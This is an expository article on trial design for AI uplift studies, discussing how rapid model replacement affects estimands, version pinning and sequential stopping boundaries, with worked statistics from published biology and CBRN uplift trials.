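# Sequential and Adaptive Trial Designs for AI Uplift Studies When Models Are Quickly Replaced

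## Human uplift studies and how fast their models are replaced

A human uplift study is a randomised trial that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task. Investigators randomly assign volunteers to groups called arms. One arm works with the model, and the control arm works without it, usually with an ordinary internet connection. Because assignment is random, a difference between the arms that is too large for chance to explain is evidence that the model caused it. Most of these studies test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tasks often have misuse potential, and investigators want to know whether a novice with a chatbot can do laboratory work, or plan an attack, that the same novice could not manage with a search engine.

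Developers and governments use the results of uplift studies when they decide how to release and safeguard a model. The common alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for the model, which is quick and cheap but doesn't test how a person performs with the model. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials with at least two arms. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. One difficulty that Paskov and colleagues describe is rapid model iteration. The model that participants use in the last week may not be the one that the investigators specified at the start.

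Drug trials rarely face this problem, because a drug's formula stays the same for the years a trial may take. But medical statisticians have wanted shorter, more flexible trials for other reasons, and they have developed two families of methods. Sequential designs let investigators analyse the data at planned points and stop if the answer is already clear. Adaptive designs let them change the trial while it runs, for instance its size or its treatments, under rules they wrote beforehand. Whether these methods help when the treatment is soon replaced depends on how uplift studies work in practice and how quickly the models change.

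### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest uplift trial so far in a physical biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Active Site recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and randomised them in a single batch, 77 to the LLM arm and 76 to the control arm. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

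The five tasks were micropipetting as a warm-up, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The middle three formed the core of the trial, since together they model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone and received objectives but no protocols. Both arms could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums without posting. The LLM arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. All participants took a four-hour course in using LLMs before randomisation, so that neither arm started better prepared. The staff who judged the samples did not know which arm they came from, but participants could not be blinded to whether they had LLM access.

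The study had five tasks and several ways to score each, so some comparison was likely to favour one arm by chance. Researchers guard against this by choosing a primary outcome in advance, the one result on which the main conclusion rests. Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the LLM arm (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%) completed all three.

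### What the numbers mean

The analysis of such a result starts from the null hypothesis, here the assumption that LLM access makes no difference to the chance of success. Under that assumption the arms would still differ a little, because one will happen to contain more able or luckier people. The z-statistic compares the observed difference with the size of difference that chance typically produces:

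z = (p₁ − p₀) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) ]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the success rates in the LLM arm and the control arm, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in those arms, and p is the success rate in both arms combined. The denominator is the standard error. In the Active Site trial, the difference was −1.4 percentage points and the standard error was about 3.8 points, so z was about −0.36. We would expect a value near zero if the null hypothesis were true.

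The p-value converts this into the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the LLM arm as the one observed. Trialists declare uplift if the p-value falls below alpha, the probability they will accept of declaring uplift when there is none. Hong and colleagues set alpha at 5% and tested only for a benefit. With a z-statistic, this means that z has to exceed 1.645.

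The researchers had planned a z-test, but nine successes among 153 people are too few for its approximations to hold. They replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, before they learned which arm each person had been in. The p-value was 0.759, meaning that if nine people were going to succeed whatever their arm, random assignment would put four or more of them in the LLM arm about three times in four. With five successes in the control arm, the LLM arm would have needed thirteen for a significant result.

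A failure to find uplift is informative only if the trial could have found it. Power is the probability of detecting uplift of a stated size if it exists, and it depends on the number of participants, alpha, the size of the effect and how common success is. Hong and colleagues aimed for about 75 people per arm and 90% power. They assumed from pilot simulations that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm would complete the core tasks, a difference of 21.6 points. With 75 people per arm, the standard error would be about 7.5 points, so z would average about 2.9 and exceed 1.645 in about 90% of trials.

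The assumptions turned out to be far too optimistic, though not evenly so:

| Task | Planned, control | Planned, LLM | Observed, control | Observed, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Cell culture went about as planned in the control arm and better than planned in the LLM arm, but nearly everyone failed the other two tasks. The primary outcome required all three, so its success rate could be no higher than that of the hardest task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, notes that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

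Outside forecasters made a similar mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were in: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction. The median forecast was 12% for the control arm and 27% for the LLM arm. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. A future trial that sets its sample size by expert opinion could easily repeat Active Site's planning error.

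Hong and colleagues later calculated the trial's actual power, given the 6.6% success rate in the control arm. They expressed the effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of success (successes divided by failures) in the LLM arm divided by the odds in the control arm. The trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would mean success for roughly 12% of the LLM arm, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The planned effect, 18.8% against 40.4%, is an odds ratio of about 2.9. The trial would therefore have missed an effect that large about one time in four, and it would have missed a doubling of the odds, which many people would consider worrying, nearly two times in three.

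The other results mildly favor uplift. The LLM arm did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on cell culture, where the p-value was 0.059. Among the 128 participants who kept attending, the p-value for cell culture was 0.025, though Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several secondary outcomes. The LLM arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, according to the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcome, but it uses far more of the data. Together, the results make a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices unlikely, but a modest one is still quite possible.

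### New models during and after the trial

The models behind those results changed during the eight weeks. At the first session, the LLM arm could choose among several OpenAI models (including o3 and GPT-4.5), Google's Gemini 2.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Hong and colleagues had defined the treatment by developer and model family, not by version, so participants received new releases while the trial ran. GPT-5 was added on 7 August, at session 28, and was available for the last 12 sessions. Claude Opus 4.1 was added on 18 August, at session 35, and was available for the last five. These additions make it harder to say which treatment the trial measured.

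A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, counted four new frontier models that launched during the eight-week trial, or one every two weeks. This count covers the whole industry, so an investigator testing a single developer's model would see fewer launches. But models within one product line were also replaced quickly. Anthropic published the system card (its report on the model's safety tests) for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and less than thirteen weeks later the trial's participants were using its successor. An eight-week trial that started at a random point in such an interval would more likely than not still be running when the next model launched.

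The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session and nearly eight months after the first, so publication took longer than the laboratory work. Its reference list already included documentation for three newer models from the same developers: Gemini 3 Pro (December 2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026). By December 2026, all the models in the trial were well behind the frontier.

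A model can be replaced while participants are still using it, which is a problem of study design, or between the last session and the published result, which is mostly a problem of analysis, review and writing. Sequential methods address the first problem. If Active Site had stopped its study at the halfway point and the later steps had taken just as long, the result would have come out four weeks earlier in a span of about 34 weeks.

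New models have also come out during other uplift studies. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with or without LLMs. Some participants worked through tasks over two months. Overall, access to LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection, and the investigators added it to the available models. Only 11% of participants used it, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect on the results. A late addition may therefore matter little when few participants use it, but it would be risky to assume the same when the new model is much better and everyone switches to it.

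When sessions are short, there is little chance that a new model will appear while a participant is working. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. In it, 527 participants each spent one or two days writing attack plans with a model that Amazon had not yet released, and experts graded the plans. The study found material uplift in the radiological domain. Before release, Amazon trained the model further and updated its content filters, and a follow-up test with the same criteria no longer showed uplift above the thresholds. The study was meant to lead to such changes, so its results were needed before deployment.

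A study can test a written plan in a day much more easily than eight weeks of bench work, so only some uplift studies can use this approach. For long studies, the METR post proposes a separate schedule of rigorous trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with benchmarks filling the gaps between trials. Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release, which is too short for a trial of this kind. Results will therefore arrive late, and the proposal depends on the developer being able to tighten safeguards afterwards. The post acknowledges that this does not work when a release cannot be reversed or the risk in the meantime is intolerable.

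An old result can remain in use for a long time because nothing has replaced it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still cites the Active Site trial on uplift in laboratory tasks, more than a year after the trial's last session. It compares the trial's result with the much larger effect another study found on computer-based tasks, and suggests that uplift may be greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That contrast is plausible, and the two studies used models from roughly the same period, but neither measured how far a novice would get with the models of late 2026.

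### Interim rules in published studies

An interim analysis, or look, is an analysis of the accumulated data before the trial is complete. Investigators who want to act on one must set the rule for doing so in advance, because someone who looks often and stops at the first good result will declare uplift too readily. A search for such rules covered three published uplift studies: the trial by Hong and colleagues, the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, and the planning study by Gupta and colleagues. None of the accounts mentions a planned look, a stopping boundary or a criterion for giving up.

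Three studies are a small sample, and the lack of any mention of interim analyses in a paper is only weak evidence that none were planned. Hong and colleagues registered a separate statistical analysis plan, which could contain details that the paper omits, and Paskov and colleagues note that published uplift studies often leave out methods for security reasons. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies, eight of which the search did not cover. Several of those eight had ten or fewer participants, so an interim analysis would have had little data to use. Still, if interim analyses were routine in this field, at least one of its largest recent studies would probably mention them.

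The investigators did change their studies along the way. On the second day of the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues introduced an easier standard for moving on from micropipetting because few participants were passing the original one. After the last session, they lowered the threshold for success in virus production to allow for the small quantities of material that participants had received. They made the second change before unblinding, when nobody analysing the data knew who had been in which arm, so they could not choose a threshold to suit a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues ended data collection early for one of their eight benchmarks after participants found its questions online. All of these changes were sensible responses to surprises, and none was prompted by a difference between the arms. Blinding protected the Active Site changes well enough, but it would not protect a decision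 to stop because the LLM arm was ahead, since someone would have to compare the arms to make that decision.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, when the Active Site team had data from 27 sessions and 12 sessions left. The team kept to the planned end date and gave GPT-5 to the LLM arm. They could instead have ended the trial then, kept the old models until the last day, or started a new arm. Each choice would have produced a different trial. Anyone planning an uplift study on a model that will soon be replaced has to decide when to stop and what to do when a successor is released. They should decide before the first participant arrives, when nobody knows which choice will give the most favourable result.

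## What a trial measures when its model changes

The Active Site team gave GPT-5 to the LLM arm partway through, so their trial measured the effect of a changing set of models. If they had withheld it, the trial would have measured the effect of an older set. A trial's estimand is the exact quantity it is designed to estimate. Investigators who leave the estimand vague can't say whether a new model is part of the treatment or an interruption to it.

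Drug trials have an international standard for estimands, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020). ICH is the council through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. In the summary by ECRIN, a European clinical research network, an estimand specifies the treatment, the population, the outcome, a summary measure such as a difference in success rates, and how to handle intercurrent events. Intercurrent events occur after treatment starts and either prevent investigators from measuring the outcome or change what the measurement means.

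EFSPI (2025), a federation of statisticians in the drug industry, uses the diabetes drug dapagliflozin to illustrate the problem. The outcome was the change in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, over 24 weeks. The sponsor proposed to exclude data collected after a patient started additional "rescue" medication. But patients whose blood sugar stays high are the most likely to need rescue, so the exclusions would remove many of the worst results, and more of them from whichever arm was doing worse.

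The ICH addendum lists five strategies for such events. The treatment policy strategy counts all patients' outcomes, whether or not they took rescue medication. The hypothetical strategy estimates what would have happened if nobody had taken it. The while-on-treatment strategy uses outcomes only up to the event. The composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome, for instance by counting anyone who needs rescue as a failure. The principal stratum strategy restricts the question to patients who would not have needed rescue in either arm.

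Statisticians disagree about how freely to use these strategies. An early draft of the addendum, published by the FDA (the US drug regulator), questioned whether the treatment policy effect is always the most relevant for a decision. Fleming (2025) regrets that many trials now propose the hypothetical, while-on-treatment or principal stratum strategy for their main outcome, because all three rely on what happens after randomisation.

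A model release is an unusual intercurrent event because participants' actions don't affect its date, so investigators can cut off the data from both arms on the same day and still compare them fairly. But if participants choose when to switch, those who are struggling may switch first, which creates the same difficulty as in the diabetes trial.

### Four possible estimands

An uplift study could aim at any of four quantities:

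| Estimand | Meaning | Decision it informs | What a replacement does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot effect | Uplift from one model version, held fixed throughout | Whether to release that version, and with what safeguards | Leaves the estimate valid for a model that fewer people use |
| Period effect | Uplift from whatever frontier models are available between two dates | How much protection society needs against novices with current AI | Becomes part of the treatment |
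| Version effects | A separate uplift for each version | Whether a successor needs tighter safeguards than its predecessor | Creates a new treatment that needs its own participants and controls |
| Principle effect | Uplift from a lasting feature, such as access to a capable assistant | Long-term policy on access to AI | Nothing, if the new model still has the feature |

The Amazon study of an unreleased model aimed to estimate something close to a snapshot effect, because the company had to decide about that specific model. Active Site's trial aimed to estimate a period effect, since Hong and colleagues defined the treatment by developer and model family.

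A period effect is an average over models, so it depends on when they come out. Suppose one model raises the success rate by 5 percentage points and its successor raises it by 15. If 60% of the LLM arm use only the old model and 40% use only the new one, the period effect is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 points, which is not the effect of either model. If the successor had launched earlier and the shares were reversed, the period effect would have been 11 points. A government that wants to know what novices could do in a given summer can use the average, but a developer who used it to make a decision about the successor would badly underestimate that model's effect.

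Estimating a separate effect for each model version avoids averaging across versions but requires many more people. Active Site's plan gave about 90% power to detect a difference of 21.6 points. Suppose that half of the LLM arm had used one model and half its successor, each compared with its own half of the control arm. The standard error for each model's effect would have risen from about 7.5 points to about 10.5, and the power to detect the same effect would have fallen to roughly 65%. The difference between the two models' effects would have had a standard error of about 15 points, twice the original, so the team would have needed four times as many people to detect a 21.6-point difference between versions with about 90% power.

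Even that calculation assumes that each participant uses only one version. In the actual trial, participants worked with older models for weeks before GPT-5 arrived. What they had learned or ruined by then affected their final results, so no analysis could cleanly separate GPT-5's contribution.

The principle effect is the most durable of the four and the hardest to define. "A capable assistant" could describe GPT-4.5 or a model released two years later, and few people would expect the same uplift from both.

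### Intervention fidelity

Intervention fidelity is how closely the treatment participants receive matches the one the study design specifies. In a RAND-led interview study, Paskov and colleagues rated nine challenges by how specific they are to LLMs. Only intervention fidelity got the highest rating, reserved for problems with little or no precedent in earlier trials. That rating may overstate its novelty, since investigators of health apps have struggled with changing software for years. An outside company's ability to change the treatment without telling the investigators is more distinctive of LLM studies.

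The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are only part of that treatment. A developer can also change the system prompt (standing instructions that users usually don't see), the safety filters or the model's tools. One interviewee in a cybersecurity study described "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" than when the team began designing its experiment. The interviewee concluded that the developer had updated the model, and the team could no longer get the earlier snapshot. This is one person's account, and Paskov and colleagues don't estimate how often unannounced changes happen. A team that didn't compare refusals over time would probably have missed this change.

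Paskov and colleagues distinguish upgrades that reach all treated participants at once from changes that reach them unevenly. After a uniform upgrade, the comparison between the arms can remain valid, but the trial then measures the effect of exposure to a changing system over a stated period. Uneven changes are worse because people in the same arm receive materially different treatments at the same time. Paskov and colleagues consider this a threat to internal validity, the grounds for attributing a difference between the arms to the treatment.

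After an uneven change, random assignment still protects the comparison between the whole LLM arm and the whole control arm. The investigators can attribute the difference to access to this mixture of versions, even if they can't say what the mixture was. The serious errors come from comparing people within the LLM arm. For example, if a new filter responds to how someone uses the model, the people who encounter it may be the most persistent or the most skilled, and their results would differ even without the filter.

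The timing of enrolment also affects whether an upgrade is uniform. Active Site's participants all started together, so GPT-5 became available to everyone at the same point in the study. In a trial that enrols a few people each week, the same release would come on some participants' first day and on others' last.

The interviewees' main proposed remedy is access to fixed versions of a model. Developers would guarantee access to a snapshot for the length of a study and give explicit identifiers to both the model and its surrounding configuration. If a snapshot is too sensitive for wide access, researchers could use it in a secure environment. All of this depends on developers, and only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence of how willing developers are to cooperate.

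### The case against locking the treatment

Digital health researchers have argued for over a decade about whether to keep a product unchanged during a trial. In *Trials of Intervention Principles*, Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2015) argue against this for apps, websites and sensors that help people change their behaviour. They give two reasons. Technology and users' expectations change during a long trial, so the investigators validate a tool that is already outdated. A large trial also exposes faults that pilot testing missed, and a team that isn't allowed to correct them spends its budget testing a product it knows is defective.

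Pham, Wiljer and Cafazzo (2016), in *Beyond the Randomized Controlled Trial*, cite an average of 5.5 years from enrolment to publication for randomised trials. They also examined 71 trials of health apps registered between November 2014 and November 2015, found that 80% used a randomised controlled design, and concluded that methods had barely changed despite the calls for faster ones. Mohr and colleagues had published their proposal only in July 2015, so the review came too early to show whether anyone would adopt it.

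Mohr and colleagues propose that investigators test the principle behind an app and let the app improve during the trial. Before the trial, the team writes a principle statement, which names the strategies under test, the features that deliver them and the intended outcome. Anything in the statement stays fixed, and the team may change the rest. Their example is MyFitnessPal, an app for losing weight and exercising more through goal setting, self-monitoring and feedback. The team could add a barcode scanner, since it only makes logging food easier. They probably could not add social networking, because users might then lose weight out of accountability to their friends, which is a different strategy.

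The team judges each proposed change against the first version of the app as well as the latest one, because a series of harmless changes can add up to a different treatment. To limit bias, investigators can monitor how people use the app without seeing the control arm's results. They document every change and report it with the results.

For the analysis, Mohr and colleagues sketch a model in which all versions share one underlying effect. In simplified notation:

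Y = μ + Z · β · g · h + ε

Here Y is a participant's outcome, μ is the average outcome without the app, and Z is 1 for people who have the app and 0 for the control arm. β is the effect of the best version when someone uses it fully. The factor g, between 0 and 1, is how close a given version comes to the best one, and h, also between 0 and 1, accounts for incomplete use. ε is random variation. The equation is plausible for an app that gradually approaches its potential. It fits LLMs less well because the best version is usually the newest, so β would change meaning with every major release.

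Mohr and colleagues call the framework an initial proposal and accept that a mid-trial change can still ruin a trial. They also expect most changes to be minor and infrequent, but changes from one frontier model to the next are often large and frequent.

### The case for pinned versions

Pinning a model means using one fixed snapshot for the whole study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper with 33 guidelines for uplift studies, recommends pinning to protect internal validity. If a developer updates a model midway without notice, participants in the LLM arm receive different treatments, and the investigators may never find out. Pinning also helps other researchers repeat a study if the developer keeps the old version available.

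In the paper's reporting template, a well-formed claim includes the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison condition, the study period, and a statement that any wider conclusion needs more evidence. A period effect can fit this template because the paper accepts "assignment to access" as a treatment definition, alongside access to a pinned version. Its main criticism is of investigators who test an unspecified mixture and then write that "AI" improves performance. The paper acknowledges that its framework has not been piloted or systematically reviewed by the research community. The case for pinning therefore rests on reasoning and older trial practice.

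Neither paper discusses the other, but a defender of pinning would have two good replies to Mohr and colleagues. First, a principle is only as fixed as the investigators' judgement about which changes matter. An uplift study tests the model's capability, so a much better successor resembles the social network more than the barcode scanner. Second, Mohr and colleagues write for teams that build an app and want it to work, whereas investigators of misuse are usually measuring somebody else's product and have little reason to improve it during the trial, beyond repairing a broken interface.

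Mohr and colleagues could answer that pinning yields a precise result about a model that people have stopped using. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* concedes part of this. It lists testing a single model and then drawing conclusions about AI assistance in general as a threat to validity, and it says that AI systems change faster than experiments can follow. A real attacker would also switch to a better model on the day it came out, which participants in a pinned trial are not allowed to do.

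How much this objection matters depends on the result. If novices gained a lot from an old model, they will probably gain at least as much from a more capable successor, unless its safeguards are tighter or the control arm's ordinary tools have also improved. A pinned trial that finds uplift therefore keeps much of its value after the model is replaced. A finding of no uplift doesn't show that the successor will also provide none, so it can lose most of its value within months.

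On balance, pinning is the better default when a developer will provide a snapshot. Researchers can combine several pinned trials to learn about a principle, but they can't recover one snapshot's effect from a trial that mixed several. The exception is a study whose users need to know what people could do with all the AI available at the time.

### A silent change in refusals

If a developer tightens a safety filter in the fourth week of an eight-week trial and tells nobody, participants may no longer be receiving the treatment that a trial of the snapshot effect was designed to study. The investigators could try the hypothetical strategy and estimate what would have happened without the change, but they would need to know when the filter changed and whom the change affected. They would need the same information to estimate version effects.

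The period effect is still well defined, because whatever the developer did was part of the access that people had. EIWG (2025), a working group of industry statisticians, reports that some in the field believe only the treatment policy strategy can cover events that nobody has identified, whereas the others require investigators to specify each event. However, investigators would not know whether a small period effect reflected a weak model or a strict filter.

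For the principle effect, the answer depends on the principle statement. A model that refuses most laboratory questions is no longer a capable assistant for that work, even if its name stays the same. The statement could set a minimum, such as the share of a fixed set of test questions that the model must answer. If the team asked the model those questions every day, the team would also learn roughly when a filter changed, which would help with all four estimands.

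### A better model halfway through

To measure a snapshot effect, the team withholds the new model and finishes the trial with the old one. This is harder when the new model is public, since participants in either arm may try it at home. To measure a period effect, the team gives the new model to the whole LLM arm at once, as Active Site did. GPT-5 arrived late in that trial, so the result mostly reflects earlier models.

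Measuring a version effect requires new participants, randomised between the successor and a control condition, as in platform trials. A trial of the principle effect can switch to the new model if the principle statement allowed for it. But if uplift then appears, it could be due to the new model alone rather than the principle, and the investigators would need results from before the switch to tell which.

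### A model withdrawn during the trial

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The models had been out for only days, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 became generally available again on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved.

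An eight-week trial of Fable 5 running throughout those weeks would have lost the model for about a third of its length. Pinning a snapshot would not have helped, because a snapshot on a developer's servers becomes unavailable when the developer has to switch it off. The team could have paused both arms until July, if staff, laboratory space and living samples allowed it. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Fable 5 came back with additional safeguards, and 9to5Google describes a higher chance that it would hand a request over to a safer model. A snapshot trial with the standard safeguards on would therefore have been testing a new treatment once the model returned.

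The while-on-treatment strategy would use results from both arms up to 12 June. That works for intermediate steps that participants have already attempted, but not for an outcome like Active Site's, which required three long tasks. The composite strategy would count everyone who lost access as a failure, which would push the LLM arm's success rate towards zero regardless of how much Fable 5 helps novices. The hypothetical strategy would estimate what participants would have achieved with uninterrupted access, but with a third of the sessions missing, that estimate would rest mainly on assumptions.

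The withdrawal would disrupt trials of the other estimands less. A trial of the period effect would continue with the remaining models, and its result would correctly describe a summer in which one leading model was unavailable for nearly three weeks. In a trial of the principle effect, the team could move everyone to another capable assistant. For version effects, the team would treat Fable 5 before and after the withdrawal as two versions, probably with too few people to estimate the effect of either.

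Each of these responses is easier to defend if the protocol specifies it in advance. The protocol should state one primary estimand, the identifiers of the model and its safeguards, and separate rules for handling an upgrade, a silent change and a withdrawal.

The choice also affects what investigators can learn from an early analysis. In a pinned trial, the halfway and final analyses estimate the same effect, the final one more precisely. In a trial of the period effect, the first half of the data may come entirely from models that are no longer used in the second half, so a promising or disappointing early result may be a poor predictor of the final one.

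## Planned interim analyses and alpha spending

In a trial of one pinned model, every look estimates the same effect, so the investigators could reasonably stop as soon as the answer is clear. But each look is another opportunity for a false positive. Suppose access to the model makes no difference, and the team runs a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, meaning that it declares a difference whenever z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With one analysis at the end, the team will be wrong in 5% of such trials. University of Washington's *Lecture 4*, from a course on clinical trials, gives the error rates for a team that applies the same test repeatedly at equal intervals:

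| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |

A team that kept looking without limit would be certain to declare a difference eventually.

In 1969, Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published calculations of how repeated looks at the data inflate the false-positive rate, but few doctors could follow them. Five years later, McPherson published two small tables in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, one showing the inflation and the other giving stricter p-value thresholds to correct for it. For ten looks, the 5% threshold at each look became 1.07%. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, say uptake was slow partly because trial teams in the 1970s worked with paper forms and hand calculators and seldom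 had interim data in time to act on them.

### Why the looks are correlated

If the two looks used entirely separate groups of people, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The actual figure is lower because the final analysis includes everyone from the halfway analysis. Let Z₁ be the z-statistic from the first half of the participants alone, and Z₂ the one from the second half alone. With no uplift, each behaves roughly like an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The final z-statistic combines them:

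Z = (Z₁ + Z₂) / √2

The correlation between Z₁ and Z is 1/√2, about 0.71. A misleading result at halfway therefore often persists to the end, in which case the team makes one error rather than two. But some misleading results appear only at halfway or only at the end, so the total error rate still exceeds 5%.

For looks at other times, statisticians use the information fraction t, the share of the planned statistical information collected so far. They also define a running total of the evidence, B(t) = √t · Z(t). Each new group of participants adds an independent amount to B, and with no uplift the variance of B(t) is simply t. For an earlier look at s and a later one at t, the covariance of the two running totals is s, because the data up to s are all that they share. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the correlation, which is the same for the z-statistics:

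Corr[Z(s), Z(t)] = s / √(s · t) = √(s/t)

With three equally spaced looks, the correlation is thus 0.71 between the first and second, 0.82 between the second and third, and 0.58 between the first and third. A very early look is almost independent of the final one. In the Washington lecture's example, with looks after 10 and 10,000 observations, the error rate is close to the full 9.75% for two independent tests.

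If there is uplift, Z(t) has mean θ√t, where θ is the average z-statistic at the end of the trial. If we assume that the z-statistics are jointly normal, we can compute the probability of crossing any set of boundaries from their means and correlations. Standard practice still relies on this assumption, according to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026). The assumption holds for many kinds of test when samples are large, so uplift studies with large enough samples can use the boundaries from medical trials unchanged.

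For a yes-or-no outcome, t is n/N, the number of participants with a known outcome divided by the number planned. This can differ greatly from the share of the trial's scheduled time that has passed. Everyone in the Active Site trial started together, and anyone who hadn't finished the core tasks halfway through the sessions might still do so. Almost no outcomes were known at that point, so t was far below one half.

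### Haybittle-Peto, Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

Abraham Wald developed the first formal sequential test in 1943 for weapons testing. It required a decision after every observation, and few clinical trials can do that. Group sequential designs have only a few looks at the data, each after a new group of participants, and Stata's *Introduction to group sequential designs* credits Pocock's 1977 paper with making them practical. For each look, investigators set a stopping boundary, the value the z-statistic must reach for the trial to stop.

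J. L. Haybittle proposed the simplest boundary in 1971, and Richard Peto and colleagues recommended a similar one. The team requires very strong evidence at every interim look, such as z above 3, and then uses the ordinary threshold of 1.96 at the end. A later version lowers the final p-value threshold to account for the interim looks. With three looks and a one-sided alpha of 2.5%, the team requires a p-value below 0.001 at the first two looks and below 0.025 − 2 × 0.001 = 0.023 at the last. The chance of a false positive at least once can't exceed the sum of the chances at each look, so the overall error stays within 2.5%. This holds for any joint distribution of the test statistics, so the rule works with any valid test and any spacing of the looks.

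Its weakness is that the threshold drops suddenly at the final look. Suppose that z is 3.0 at the second of three looks, just short of the 3.09 that corresponds to a p-value of 0.001, and 2.1 at the end. The running total B has fallen from 2.45 to 2.1, so participants in the last third of the trial did slightly better without the model. The team would now declare uplift, even though it did not do so at the second look, when the evidence was stronger.

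Stuart Pocock used the same threshold c at every look, chosen so that the probability of crossing it at least once, if there is no effect, equals alpha. For three looks at a two-sided alpha of 5%, c is 2.289. The drawback is that a team with a z-statistic of 2.1 at the final analysis has to report no significant difference, although the same data would have been significant in a trial without interim looks. Pocock recommends against the procedure, according to the Washington lecture.

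Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming (1979) held the threshold for the running total constant instead. Stopping when B(t) reaches a is the same as stopping when Z(t) reaches a/√t. For three looks a is 2.004, so the first boundary is 2.004/√(1/3) = 3.471 and the second is 2.004/√(2/3) = 2.454. This is the steepest decline that avoids the reversal problem, because a trial below the boundary can cross it later only if its running total has risen.

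Early looks require a larger maximum sample size, which is the number of participants needed if the trial never stops early. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the results below for three equally spaced looks, a one-sided alpha of 2.5% and 90% power. The same boundaries apply to a two-sided test at 5%.

| | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
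| Boundary at first look (t = 1/3) | 2.289 | 3.471 |
| Boundary at second look (t = 2/3) | 2.289 | 2.454 |
| Boundary at final look (t = 1) | 2.289 | 2.004 |
| Maximum sample size, compared with no looks | +15.1% | +1.6% |
| Average sample size if the effect is as planned | −28% | −20% |
| Average sample size if there is no effect | +14% | +1% |
| Chance of stopping at first look if the effect is as planned | 39% | 6% |

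A trial that needs 75 people per arm without interim analyses would need up to 87 with Pocock's boundary and up to 77 with O'Brien and Fleming's. If there is no effect, both designs need more than 75 per arm on average, because these one-sided rules stop a trial early only for a clear benefit. Adding a futility boundary, which ends a trial that is unlikely to succeed, would lower these averages.

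Medical trialists have mostly come to prefer conservative boundaries such as O'Brien-Fleming, partly because these increase the required sample size only slightly and partly because trialists distrust early results. The first patients may differ from later ones, and staff may still be learning the protocol. Similar problems could easily affect uplift studies. The Active Site team, for example, had to relax its micropipetting standard on the second day.

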